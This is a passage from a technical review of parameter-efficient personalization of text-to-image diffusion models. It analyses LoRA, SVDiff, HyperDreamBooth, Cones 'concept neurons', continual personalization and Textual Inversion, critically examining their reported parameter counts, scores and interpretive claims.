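Both measurements pick out early single-stream blocks, so these are a sensible first choice for training a subject in only part of such a model. However, the measurements are indirect evidence about a taught subject. *SplitFlux* used an object detector to decide whether the content had changed, and a detector that can tell a dog from a cat can't necessarily tell one corgi from another. *CRAFT* located the subject in attention maps, which show where the model reads from the photograph and would look much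 the same for a different dog of the same size in the same place. A direct counterpart to Custom Diffusion would teach FLUX one particular dog several times, training a different group of weights each time with settings tuned for that group, and then compare the results with photographs of the dog not used in training.

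## How few numbers a new subject needs: low-rank and singular-value training

Custom Diffusion stores 75 megabytes for one subject, or about 19 million numbers. Other methods train a few hundred thousand numbers per subject, and one trains about 30,000. Counts this small could mean that a subject is a small item stored in a small part of the network, but that depends on what the counts measure.

### Intrinsic dimension

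Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers a training problem needs. They begin with a toy problem in which 1,000 weights are split into ten groups of 100, and a solution is any setting where the first group adds up to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These are only ten constraints, so from any solution the weights can move in 990 independent directions without breaking one. The intrinsic dimension is the difference, $1{,}000 - 990 = 10$.

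Nobody can calculate this for a real neural network, so Li and colleagues estimate it by training in a random subspace:

$$\theta^{(D)} = \theta_0^{(D)} + P\,\theta^{(d)}$$

Here $\theta_0^{(D)}$ holds the network's $D$ starting weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix of size $D \times d$, and training changes only the $d$ numbers in $\theta^{(d)}$. The experimenter repeats training with larger values of $d$ until the network reaches 90 per cent of the performance of ordinary training. Li and colleagues chose 90 per cent because the $d$ needed to match ordinary training exactly varied widely and was sometimes almost as large as $D$. A network with 199,210 weights that reads handwritten digits needed a $d$ of about 750 to reach 90 per cent. Across 20 networks for the same task, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 but the required $d$ by a factor of only 1.33, so in this family the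 required $d$ reflects the task more than the network.

The directions in $P$ have to be random. Otherwise, someone who had already trained the network could draw a straight line from the starting weights to the finished ones and train only the distance along it, so every problem would have dimension one. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest $d$ at which a random $d$-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. Taken literally, this is very strict, because if all the solutions lie in a bounded region, a random plane may miss it, and the intrinsic dimension then equals the full number of weights. For practical use, Araya and colleagues suggest accepting a small chance of a miss or also counting near-solutions, much as the 90 per cent threshold does.

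*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) applied the test to fine-tuning, with a pretrained language model's weights as the starting point $\theta_0$. In that work, BERT-base, a language model with 110 million weights, needed only 1,861 numbers to learn to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases, a result that *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) cites.

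No one seems to have published a run of this test on an image generator learning a new subject. It would need a different threshold, because 90 per cent of a similarity score does not mean the same thing as 90 per cent of an accuracy. In the comparison by Ruiz and colleagues, 90 per cent of DreamBooth's scores on Stable Diffusion would be 0.723 on CLIP-I and 0.601 on DINO. Textual Inversion, which trains only the 768 numbers of one token embedding, scored 0.780 and 0.569. At the 90 per cent threshold, 768 numbers would therefore be enough for a new subject by CLIP-I but not by DINO.

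Low-rank and singular-value methods give a weaker kind of result. If a method trains $n$ numbers and the model then draws the subject well, $n$ numbers are enough when they sit where that method puts them. So $n$ is an upper bound on the number of free parameters a subject needs. Li and colleagues measure how many random directions are needed, and that number could be larger than $n$ because the method's designer chose its directions.

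### Three ways to shrink the update

One key matrix in Stable Diffusion v1 has 320 rows and 768 columns, so full training changes 245,760 numbers. A rank-one LoRA for the same matrix trains one column of 320 numbers and one row of 768, or 1,088 in total.

SVDiff, the method of Han and colleagues, uses the singular value decomposition of the pretrained matrix,

$$W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,V^{\top}$$

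Each column of $V$ is a direction that the matrix can receive as input, the matching column of $U$ is the direction it sends out in response, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of that connection. Han and colleagues freeze both sets of directions and train only a spectral shift $\delta$:

$$W_\delta = U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(\sigma + \delta)\big)\,V^{\top}$$

Singular values cannot be negative, so the ReLU function replaces any negative values with zero. The number of singular values equals the length of the matrix's shorter side, so the example matrix has 320. Convolution kernels have four dimensions, so Han and colleagues first flatten them into matrices.

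HyperDreamBooth, a 2023 method for faces from several of DreamBooth's authors, starts from LoRA and splits each thin matrix into a frozen random part and a small trained part:

$$\Delta W = A_{\text{aux}}\,A_{\text{train}}\,B_{\text{train}}\,B_{\text{aux}}$$

At rank one and with the paper's settings, $A_{\text{train}}$ has 100 numbers and $B_{\text{train}}$ has 50, whatever the size of the matrix. That makes about 30,000 numbers for the whole model, or 120 kilobytes. A separate network, trained beforehand on many faces, predicts these numbers from a single photograph, and a short round of fine-tuning at a higher rank then adds detail. The count of 30,000 excludes both what the predicting network learned about faces in general and the detail added by fine-tuning. Because the frozen parts are random, this method is probably the closest that personalization has come to the random-subspace test,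 although it uses one fixed size instead of searching for the smallest that works.

| What training changes in a 320 × 768 matrix | Free numbers | Highest possible rank of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 245,760 | 320 |
| LoRA, rank one | 1,088 | 1 |
| Singular values (SVDiff) | 320 | 320 |
| HyperDreamBooth, rank one | 150 | 1 |

The values in the last two columns do not rise and fall together. A spectral shift has fewer free numbers than a rank-one LoRA, but it can change the matrix along all 320 of its directions.

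A spectral shift for the whole of Stable Diffusion takes up 1.7 megabytes, compared with 3.66 gigabytes for a full set of weights. The figure of about 2,200 times fewer parameters than DreamBooth comes from this ratio. The 1.7 megabytes also include one-dimensional weights such as biases, which SVDiff trains directly because they have no singular values. These weights make up 430 of the 1,404 kilobytes that belong to the U-Net.

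With so few numbers to adjust, training has to move each one further. Han and colleagues used a learning rate about 1,000 times higher than for full fine-tuning. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024) explain why in *SODA*. If a small step of full training would change the matrix by $\Delta W$, that change is $U^{\top}\Delta W\,V$ in the coordinates of the singular vectors, and training the singular values keeps only its diagonal. In the example matrix, the diagonal has 320 of the 245,760 coordinates. If the change were spread evenly over all of them, the diagonal would keep about one twenty-eighth of its length.

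Han and colleagues judged the results for single subjects mostly by eye. They trained with each method for 500 or 1,000 steps, kept the best model, and found SVDiff's pictures about as faithful as DreamBooth's in five examples. The two methods also scored similarly on text and image alignment. The image score compares pictures position by position, so a matching layout raises it as well as a matching subject. Human raters judged only pictures with two subjects, made by models trained on both subjects together, and preferred SVDiff to full training 60.9 per cent of the time.

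### What a lower rank loses

Han and colleagues tested how few singular values could change before the subject suffered by limiting the rank of the spectral shift during training. Their subjects were a teddy bear, a building and a panda sculpture. At rank one, only one singular value in each matrix can change. The model could still reproduce each subject from the training prompt. With an edited prompt, it tended to lose detail at low rank, though less for the teddy bear than for the other two. They suggest this may be because the pretrained model had already learned the concept of a teddy bear.

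This evidence is thin, with two sample prompts for each of three subjects and no scores. The training prompt is also the easiest test, since a model that had merely memorized the photographs would pass it. "Rank one" also understates the change, because the limit applied to matrices and convolution kernels and apparently let the one-dimensional weights change freely. The U-Net has about 110,000 of those weights, at four bytes each.

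The difference between familiar and unusual subjects appeared again when Han and colleagues cut training to 100 steps. SVDiff, DreamBooth and a rank-one LoRA gave similar results for most subjects, but on a sculpture of No-Face, a masked film character, LoRA learned too little and DreamBooth overfitted.

Two studies of SDXL disagree about how much rank is enough. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* trained LoRAs with seven ranks from 8 to 512 on 29 subjects. As rank increased, likeness to the subject rose and text alignment fell. At ranks 8 and 64, a yellow clock and a backpack often came out in the wrong colour, and at rank 512 the model sometimes ignored the background the prompt asked for. Zhang and colleagues, who also used subjects from the DreamBooth collection, reported that their rank-one LoRAs instead overfitted and struggled when a prompt changed the subject's texture or shape.

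The training settings are a likely reason. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* used one learning rate for every rank, while Zhang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method and used a different training objective. A higher-rank update is a sum of more terms, so it can grow faster at a fixed learning rate, and some of the low-rank runs may have stopped too early. So a wrong colour at rank 8 does not prove that a rank-8 update cannot produce the right one.

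Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the fixed directions in SVDiff limit its performance. Their method, SODA, trains the singular values and rotates one set of singular vectors. On ten subjects, training only the singular values and training only the rotation gave similar results, and training both gave better results.

### The shape of Custom Diffusion's update

LoRA and SVDiff restrict the update before training begins. Kumari and colleagues trained Custom Diffusion's key and value matrices without such a restriction, then computed the singular values of the difference $\Delta W$ between the new and old matrices. The singular values fell steeply, so a few directions accounted for much of the change.

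They then kept only the largest singular values of each difference, up to a chosen share of their total sum. Keeping 60 per cent of the sum shrank the stored update from 75 megabytes to about 15 and barely changed the alignment scores. Heavier compression reduced likeness to the subject. At 1 per cent, the model behaved much like the original, which follows prompts well but has not been trained on the subject.

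Kumari and colleagues also tried training the key and value matrices with a low-rank update from the start, and called the results sub-optimal without giving scores. This is consistent with the compression result, because compression after training starts from a finished solution and keeps the directions that matter most to it, while a low-rank run has to find good directions while confined to a few of them. In the extreme case, once the new weights are known, one number is enough to specify a point on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. LoRA has since become the standard way to personalize image generators, but people usually apply it to more than keys and values, and often at rank 64.

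The steep fall may also owe something to the captions. For a matrix that multiplies an input $x$, the gradient on one example is the product of a column and a row,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\,x^{\top}, \qquad h = Wx$$

In a key or value matrix, $x$ is a text feature, so under plain gradient descent every row of the update is a mixture of the text features that appeared in training. The subject's photographs share a short caption, "photo of a V* dog", so they contribute only a small range of features, and the 200 extra captions contribute the rest. The new word's features shift as its embedding trains, and an optimizer such as Adam makes this pattern less exact, but the update would still be somewhat concentrated in a few directions even if the subject were visually very complex.

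The directions in an update may also differ in what they do. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split trained LoRAs into rank-one pieces and measured how closely each piece aligned with the main directions of the pretrained matrix. The LoRAs were trained on Pokémon pictures or celebrity faces, plus 50 planted images that each appeared 50 times. When Yu and colleagues kept only the well-aligned pieces, the model copied the planted images no more than the base model did, and its pictures looked as good as before. With only the poorly aligned pieces, the model still copied the planted images and its pictures got worse.

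They measured copying and general quality, but not likeness to one subject. A corgi's torn ear, like a planted image, appears in only a handful of photographs. The poorly aligned pieces might hold both the ear and the copied backgrounds, in which case a filter that removes the backgrounds would also damage the ear.

### Letting training choose each layer's rank

Most people who train a LoRA give every layer the same rank. In the method of *Not All Layers Are Created Equal*, each layer $\ell$ has one extra trainable number, $\nu_\ell$, which sets its rank:

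$$\Delta W_\ell = B_\ell\,\mathrm{diag}\big(f(1;\nu_\ell), \dots, f(r_\ell;\nu_\ell)\big)\,A_\ell, \qquad r_\ell \approx \frac{-\ln(1-0.9)}{\nu_\ell}$$

The function $f$ decays exponentially, so later rank positions get less weight, and the method drops those past the 90 per cent point of the curve. If $\nu_\ell$ shrinks during training, the curve flattens and the layer gains rank. A penalty in the loss pulls every $\nu_\ell$ towards a target.

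Cross-attention layers often reached the maximum rank of 512, while many other layers fell to rank one. The pattern was largely the same for a cat, a dog, a can, a toy robot and a teapot. This consistency is useful for making smaller files, but it makes the ranks weaker evidence of where the model stores a subject. Ranks that barely change between subjects mainly reflect how this network responds to this kind of training.

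The learned ranks also depend on the loss. With the penalty, the average file was 406 megabytes. When both the penalty and a second added term were removed, the file grew to 2.7 gigabytes, close to the 2.8 gigabytes of a LoRA with rank 512 everywhere. Nearly the whole network had reached the maximum rank, yet DINO rose only from 0.689 to 0.699, and text alignment fell from 0.313 to 0.299. A layer's rank under the penalty therefore shows where extra rank lowered the rest of the loss by more than it raised the penalty, but not that the other layers had nothing to learn. The second added term rewards sharper cross-attention maps, so it can change the cross-attention layers in ways unrelated to the subject.

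At about the same file size, the method scored much higher on likeness than a LoRA of rank 64 in every layer, and slightly lower on text alignment. So where the trained numbers are placed seems to matter, as well as how many there are. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of placement, because the adaptive runs also had the added loss terms, a different initialization and half as many training steps.

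*Diffu-LoRA* compares placements more directly. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it tested a LoRA in only the attention projections and a LoRA in all six linear layers of each transformer block, which include the feed-forward layers. The wider placement had the higher DINO score for nine of 12 subjects and averaged 0.457, against 0.446 for attention alone. One dog accounted for a third of that small gap. Text alignment was almost equal. The wider placement also trains more numbers, so its advantage may come from the extra numbers rather than their location. Training stopped at 200 steps, and both averages are far below the 0.668 that DreamBooth averaged in the comparison by Ruiz and colleagues, so these models may have only partly learned some of their subjects.

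Diffu-LoRA starts with 192 rank-one components per block and removes half of them in 12 stages. It trains gates on separate data and keeps the components with the highest gate values. On the three subjects with a full set of tests, removing half the components changed DINO by 0.003 or less. Restricting the method to attention lowered DINO by at most 0.007, although text alignment fell on all three. These results show that a fixed rank includes more components than needed, but they can't show which blocks need more than others, because each block receives the same budget and the paper does not list the final ranks.

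### The count starts from a model that can already draw

These figures measure the gap between what a particular pretrained model can do and what its user wants, not how complicated the subject is. Stable Diffusion can draw the Eiffel Tower with no added numbers, but that doesn't make the tower simpler than a corgi. The teddy bear and the panda sculpture fit this reading. If the same four photographs of the corgi were used to fine-tune a model that had only ever seen furniture, the update would have to supply fur, legs and ears as well as the tear in this corgi's ear.

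A computer can rebuild the entire handwritten-digit classifier from its 750 trained numbers, about 3.2 kilobytes, and two short seeds that generate its random starting weights and directions. The 750 numbers therefore limit how much information the solution contains. A 1.7-megabyte spectral shift, by contrast, works only with the 3.66 gigabytes of trained weights it modifies. Most of what appears in a picture of the corgi comes from those weights, including the directions in $U$ and $V$ that the shift strengthens or weakens.

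### Few numbers can change every weight

A small count also says nothing about how widely the change spreads. Consider a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, and raise the 3 to 3.2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1.1 \\ 1.1 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing one free number has changed all four entries. In general, moving the singular value $\sigma_i$ by $\delta_i$ adds $\delta_i u_i v_i^{\top}$ to the matrix, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the matching columns of $U$ and $V$. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ changes unless the $j$th entry of $u_i$ or the $k$th entry of $v_i$ is zero. If the entries within each of these two columns had equal magnitude, each of the 245,760 entries in the 320 × 768 matrix would move by about $\delta_i/496$.

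LoRA can also change every weight in a matrix with few numbers, since a column times a row fills the whole matrix. In the random-subspace test, $P$ is dense, so each of the 750 numbers can change all 199,210 weights. SODA can rotate all 1,000 input directions of a matrix together using only 300 numbers, arranged in three 10 × 10 blocks.

SVDiff shifts singular values throughout the U-Net, so a model that has learned the corgi this way differs from the original in nearly every weight. No small group of weights stores the dog, because each singular value affects entries across its whole matrix. The change could be called local in the coordinates of the singular vectors, where it alters only the diagonal.

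A change confined to one place in the network can still involve many free numbers. Training a single key matrix in full, and nothing else, would use 245,760, more than eight times as many as HyperDreamBooth trains across the whole model.

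## Concept neurons: drawing a subject by setting selected weights to zero

A spectral shift changes nearly every weight in the U-Net by a small amount. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) instead set about 1% of the weights in the attention layers they searched to zero and left the rest unchanged from pretraining. Stable Diffusion 1.4 then drew a particular subject that it could not draw before. The researchers called the zeroed weights concept neurons, after brain cells that respond to one person or thing, and described them as responsible for generating the subject.

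In Cones, "neuron" means one weight, a single number in a key or value matrix. The word usually means a unit that adds up many weighted inputs and passes on the result.

### Scoring a weight

Liu and colleagues start from DreamBooth's loss $L$, which combines the error on the subject's photographs with the prior-preservation term. For each weight $\theta$, they ask whether shrinking it slightly would lower this loss. Multiplying the weight by a factor $\alpha$ just below 1 moves it by $-(1-\alpha)\theta$, so

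$$L(\alpha\theta) \approx L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Shrinking a weight slightly lowers the loss if the weight times its gradient is positive. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 0.2, shrinking the weight by 1 per cent lowers it by 0.005 and lowers the loss by about 0.001. If the weight is −0.5 and the gradient is the same, shrinking the weight moves it up towards zero, and the loss rises by about 0.001. Liu and colleagues ignored weights whose growth would lower the loss, because a weight can grow without limit but can shrink only to zero.

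A positive product at one moment is a weak test. If the signs were random, half of all weights would pass, and each gradient also depends on the noise that training happened to draw. The method therefore takes $K$ small steps, shrinking or enlarging each weight a little every time, and adds up the products. Writing $g^{(k)}$ for the gradient at step $k$ and $\rho$ for the step size,

$$\theta^{(k+1)} = \theta^{(k)}\big(1 - \rho\,\theta^{(k)} g^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta^{(k)} g^{(k)}$$

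A weight whose score exceeds a threshold $\tau$ counts as a concept neuron. The program then restores all weights to their original values, sets the concept neurons to zero and generates pictures from prompts such as "a V* cat".

### The search is itself training

Liu and colleagues introduce the criterion as a few gradient computations, and they stress that deleting the selected weights needs no further optimization. Their appendix gives a faster way to find those weights, and that is the version they used. Suppose each weight $\theta$ has its own multiplier $\xi$, so that the network computes with $\xi\theta$, and every multiplier starts at 1. By the chain rule, the gradient for a multiplier is the weight times the weight's gradient. After $K$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\beta$,

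$$\xi^{(K)} \approx 1 - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta^{(k)} g^{(k)}$$

The sum on the right is the score. A weight passes the threshold if its multiplier has dropped below $1 - \beta\tau$. Finding the concept neurons therefore amounts to training one multiplier per weight on the subject's photographs, then rounding the multipliers that fell furthest to 0 and the others back to 1.

Cones trains for about as long as competing methods do. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 steps per subject with two images per step. They trained DreamBooth for 800 steps with one image per step, and Custom Diffusion for 600 steps with four.

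Rounding a multiplier to zero is a large change, but the approximation above holds only while the multipliers stay close to 1, so the scores describe the effect of shrinking weights slightly. A weight that would fit the subject best at 90 per cent of its size gets a positive score, but deleting it reduces it too far. The scores also treat each weight separately, whereas the method deletes hundreds of thousands together. The theory therefore does not guarantee that deletion will work, and this can be confirmed only by looking at the generated pictures.

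*Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) had already adapted one fixed network to several image-classification tasks by learning which weights to switch off for each, with results comparable to those of separately fine-tuned networks. *Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) used the same sum as Cones, with the opposite sign, to decide which weights of a language model to remove during fine-tuning. It keeps the weights that training pushes away from zero and removes those that training pushes towards zero. Models pruned this way kept 5 per cent of the encoder's weights and reached 95 per cent of the full model's performance on two tasks. By the same rule, the concept neurons for a corgi are the first weights to remove when fitting the model to that corgi. Pruning removes such weights because the task can best do without them, which is nearly the opposite of their being responsible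 for it.

### One subject and four

A mask for a single subject covered 1.32 per cent of the attention weights on average. The table compares Cones with the other methods Liu and colleagues tested. The alignment scores are CLIP similarities, and with four subjects the image score is an average over all four.

| Method | Image alignment, one subject | Text alignment, one subject | Image alignment, four subjects | Text alignment, four subjects | Storage, one subject |
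|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones | 0.725 | 0.361 | 0.653 | 0.285 | 1.43 MB |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.722 | 0.352 | 0.632 | 0.269 | 72 MB |
| DreamBooth | 0.731 | 0.344 | 0.597 | 0.238 | 3.3 GB |
| Textual Inversion | 0.744 | 0.312 | 0.553 | 0.219 | not given |

With one subject, Cones scored about the same as Custom Diffusion and DreamBooth on likeness and slightly higher on text alignment. Human raters chose its pictures as the best likeness 25.2 per cent of the time, against 28.0 for DreamBooth and 20.7 for Custom Diffusion. With four subjects, Cones led on both scores and in both votes, though it beat Custom Diffusion by only about one percentage point in the vote on likeness. The raters saw only the best two of 50 pictures for each prompt, so the votes compare each method's best results.

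The masks also combine easily. Liu and colleagues found one mask for a cat and another for a wooden pot, set every weight in either mask to zero, and got pictures of both together without further training. By eye, these were clearly better than what Custom Diffusion's formula for merging subjects produced. For harder combinations, including the four-subject ones, they ran the search again using the sum of all the subjects' losses and chose only from weights already in at least one mask.

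The four-subject masks covered 7.01 per cent of the weights. Four lists of 1.32 per cent would cover only 5.28 per cent even if they shared no weights, so the individual lists behind these masks must have been longer than average. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues used a higher learning rate for several subjects. The length of a list evidently depends on the subject, the settings and $\tau$, so 1.32 per cent does not measure how much of the network one cat takes up.

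### The deleted weights did not contain the subject

A test for a storage site sets weights to zero and checks whether the subject disappears, but Cones sets the concept neurons to zero to make the model draw the subject. Before the deletion, the concept neurons for the corgi with the torn ear were ordinary weights in a model that had never seen this corgi, so they could not have stored its torn ear or its markings.

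Deleting a weight can produce something new. For example, three weights of 3, −1 and 2, each receiving an input of 1, add up to an output of 4. If drawing the corgi takes an output of 5, setting the −1 to zero achieves it. None of the three weights contained any part of the corgi, and the photographs determined only which one to delete.

Information about the subject is therefore in the list of deleted positions, which is easily large enough to hold it. Recording which 1.32 per cent of a large set of weights were chosen takes up to 0.10 bits per weight in the set. For the 19 million key and value weights that Custom Diffusion trains, that is about 240 kilobytes, roughly twice what Perfusion or the first stage of HyperDreamBooth stores for a subject. The update has the same form as any other $\Delta W$, except that each entry must be 0 or $-\theta$. Cones thus identifies where the model was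 changed and shows that changing those weights is enough to make it draw the subject.

Liu and colleagues also trained the selected weights to new values at full precision, at half precision and with only four levels, and got pictures similar to those from setting the weights to zero. They took this as a sign that the concept neurons control the subject robustly, but it may only mean that a few hundred thousand adjustable weights can be trained to draw a cat in many ways. Their other visual evidence is that the attention map for the new word shows the subject's outline once the weights are set to zero. This is to be expected of any model that has learned to use the word to place the subject.

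Some of the deletions may have nothing to do with the subject. *Not All Parameters Matter* (2025) uses the ordinary diffusion loss to train a mask over frozen U-Net weights, and the mask changes with the noisy image and the time step. This mask is meant to improve pictures in general rather than teach the model a new subject. If masking can do that, part of a Cones mask might consist of weights whose removal would improve the fit to many kinds of picture.

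To look for where a model stores a subject it can already draw, such as the Eiffel Tower, one would reverse the sign and pick the weights that raise the loss on pictures of the tower when shrunk. Pruning tests on memorized images work in a similar way, removing weights and checking whether the model gets worse at reproducing the images.

Liu and colleagues also limited the search to key and value matrices beforehand, citing Custom Diffusion, so this restriction is not a result of the search. A search over convolution kernels would have found candidates too, because nearly any layer will have some weights whose product with their gradient is positive.

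### How much two masks would share by chance

If each subject had its own weights, the masks for two subjects should overlap little. Liu and colleagues compared the masks for the cat and the wooden pot in one layer and found that only 2.42 per cent of all the concept neurons in that layer were shared. They described the concept neurons as well disentangled.

But short lists rarely overlap, whatever they contain. If two masks each pick a share $p$ of the weights at random, they have a share $p^2$ in common, and together they cover $2p - p^2$. The expected overlap is

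$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p} = \frac{0.0132}{1.9868} \approx 0.7\%$$

In a layer of 400,000 weights, the masks for the cat and the pot would each contain 5,280 weights, and would have about 70 in common by chance. An overlap of 2.42 per cent corresponds to about 250 shared weights, more than three times as many.

The layer that Liu and colleagues show may have been denser than average, since 1.32 per cent is the figure for all attention layers combined. At a density of 4.7 per cent, chance alone would produce an overlap of 2.42 per cent. Either way, the low overlap does not indicate that the model keeps cats and pots in separate places.

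Liu and colleagues searched from scratch for a single mask that would draw both subjects, and compared it with the two separate masks joined together. The results shared 53.27 per cent of their weights, whereas random masks of this size would share one or two per cent. The search therefore finds many of the same weights when it runs again on the same photographs. Nearly half the weights still differed, yet the two approaches performed similarly with two subjects, so many of the weights in a mask are replaceable.

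### The layer in the example is a self-attention layer

Liu and colleagues counted the overlap in a layer whose name contains "attn1" and follows the conventions of Diffusers, a widely used software library for running these models. In a copy of the library's transformer block that Hugging Face hosts, a comment marks `attn1` as self-attention and `attn2` as cross-attention. *Transformer for Stable Diffusion U-Net*, an annotated version of the code, uses the names the same way, and only its `attn2` takes the text features as input.

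The example is therefore the value matrix of a self-attention layer, which multiplies image features and never receives the text directly. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' appeal to Custom Diffusion, which trains keys and values only in cross-attention. Either they searched self-attention as well, or the label is a mistake. The file sizes suggest a wider search. At four bytes per position, a list of 1.32 per cent of Custom Diffusion's 19 million weights would take up 1.0 megabyte, but the file is 1.43 megabytes. The lists for two, three and four subjects are also at least 40 per cent larger than this calculation gives. Extra data in the files could explain some of the difference.

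The usual argument for choosing these matrices is that text enters the U-Net through them. If the search included self-attention, that argument applies to only some of the matrices searched. A self-attention value matrix is used for every picture, whatever the prompt, so setting its weights to zero can affect pictures unrelated to the new word.

### Subtracting the weights that every prompt uses

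Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models*, took up the term "concept neurons" for a method that teaches Stable Diffusion 1.5 one subject after another. They choose weights in a different way and then fine-tune them instead of deleting them. A captioning model first describes each photograph of the subject. Every weight in the cross-attention key and value matrices then gets the score

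$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert c_j \rVert_2$$

where $c_j$ collects the $j$th component of the text features for all the words in the caption. A high score means a large weight with a large input. Liao and colleagues keep the top 30 per cent in each row, and then only those that made the cut for every photograph.

When they did this for many different prompts, about 53 per cent of the selected weights were the same every time. They concluded that these weights serve image generation in general, used a varied set of prompts to identify them, and removed them from each subject's selection. That left about 5 per cent of the key and value weights, or 0.13 per cent of the whole model.

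The overlap follows largely from the formula. The size of a weight, $|W_{ij}|$, is the same for every prompt, so the largest weights tend to pass the 30 per cent cut-off each time. Weights that pass for only some prompts are mostly near the cut-off. Even after the subtraction, the masks of two subjects overlapped by an average of 24 per cent of their union, compared with an expected 2.6 per cent for two random masks that each cover 5 per cent of the weights.

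This score cannot identify where a particular dog is stored, because it depends on the photographs only through their captions. Two corgis whose photographs had the same captions would get the same mask, even if only one had a torn ear. Consistent with this, when Liao and colleagues replaced the words of a prompt one at a time, they found that prompts with more words in common had masks that overlapped more.

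As a control for the choice of weights, they fine-tuned an equal number of randomly chosen weights. The scores below are out of 100 and are for pictures with one subject.

| Weights that training changes | Image alignment | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Selected weights | 74.88 | 76.95 |
| The same number of random weights | 73.15 | 73.30 |

Selecting the weights improved text alignment more than likeness. Random weights still came within two points on likeness, and they scored higher than Liao and colleagues' runs of Textual Inversion (72.76) and Custom Diffusion (67.88). The new word's embedding was trained in every case, so it may explain much of their shared success. Within the key and value matrices, many different small sets of weights appear to be enough to teach a subject moderately well. This result does not automatically apply to Cones, because deleting random weights is much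 more likely to do damage than training them.

### What concept cells are

Liu and colleagues took the idea of concept neurons from neuroscience. They compare their method to functional MRI and suggest that gradients could show which weights are associated with a subject, much as blood flow in the brain shows which cells respond to a concept. But Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) explain in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* that functional MRI cannot show concept cells. It measures the combined activity of large groups of cells, and neighbouring cells in the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells are found, typically respond to unrelated things.

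The evidence comes from electrodes that surgeons implant in people with severe epilepsy to find the source of their seizures. Some single cells fire for many different photographs of one person and also for that person's written or spoken name. The study that Liu and colleagues cite, *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021), recorded 2,512 neurons in 12 patients. Sixty-one counted as concept neurons, meaning that each responded to exactly one of four pictures and responded more strongly to questions that named the thing in that picture.

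The response also stays much the same when the setting changes. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, had patients learn two different stories about the same person or place. One cell's firing rose from about 5 to about 25 spikes a second when an Argentine television host appeared in either story. Of 33 cells that responded to a person or place as the patients learned the stories, only one responded differently to the two.

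Unlike a concept cell, a weight in a U-Net has no response to record. It has the same value whether the prompt asks for a corgi or a teapot, so it is more like the strength of a connection between two cells than like a cell. Researchers recognize a concept cell because it becomes active when its concept comes up, while Liu and colleagues recognize a concept neuron because the subject appears once the weight is set to zero.

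Neuroscientists generally don't think concept cells store a person's appearance. Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that the cells carry little perceptual detail and act as pointers to more detailed representations spread across the neocortex. If a personalized image generator has anything like these cells, the embedding of the new word is a better candidate than a list of deleted weights, because it is a short vector that the rest of the network turns into a picture. *Cones 2* (2023), the follow-up to *Cones*, learns an offset to a token embedding. Its image alignment for single subjects was 0.725, the same figure that Liu and colleagues had reported for their masks, though the two sets of tests may not be directly comparable.

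## Learning a subject while every model weight stays frozen

Textual Inversion, the method that Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds one row to the table of token embeddings and trains nothing else. The row belongs to a made-up word, S*, and starts as a copy of the embedding for a rough description such as "cat" or "sculpture". Each training step puts S* into a neutral sentence such as "A photo of S*", adds noise to one of the subject's three to five photographs, and measures the usual error in the predicted noise. Training looks for

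$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y; v)) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

where $\tau(y; v)$ stands for the text features of sentence $y$ when S* has the embedding $v$. The gradient passes back through the U-Net and the text encoder, but the optimizer updates only $v$. In Stable Diffusion v1 that is 768 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes. Gal and colleagues used an earlier latent diffusion model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 5,000 steps took about two hours.

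A prompt without S* gives exactly the same pictures as before, so language drift cannot occur and the method needs no safeguard against it.

Gal and colleagues also tried two and three new words per subject, in case one vector was too little to capture it. Likeness stayed about the same, but the subject became considerably harder to place in new scenes. They also asked people to describe each subject in up to 12 or up to 30 words, so that an artist could recreate it. Those descriptions gave a poorer likeness than the single learned word, and the model followed the rest of the prompt less well.

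The learned word can still match the photographs too closely or too loosely. Embeddings near those of real words were easy to use in new scenes but lost the subject's details, while those farther away kept the details but were harder to use in new scenes. Changing the learning rate alone could move a subject from one end of this range to the other.

### Later comparisons disagree about likeness

In tests by Kumari and colleagues, Textual Inversion scored 0.827 for image alignment and 0.670 for text alignment. Human raters did not see a better likeness in its pictures than in Custom Diffusion's, despite the image-alignment score. They preferred Custom Diffusion's pictures for likeness 51.6 per cent of the time, which is within the margin of error of a tie, and for fit to the prompt 72.6 per cent of the time.

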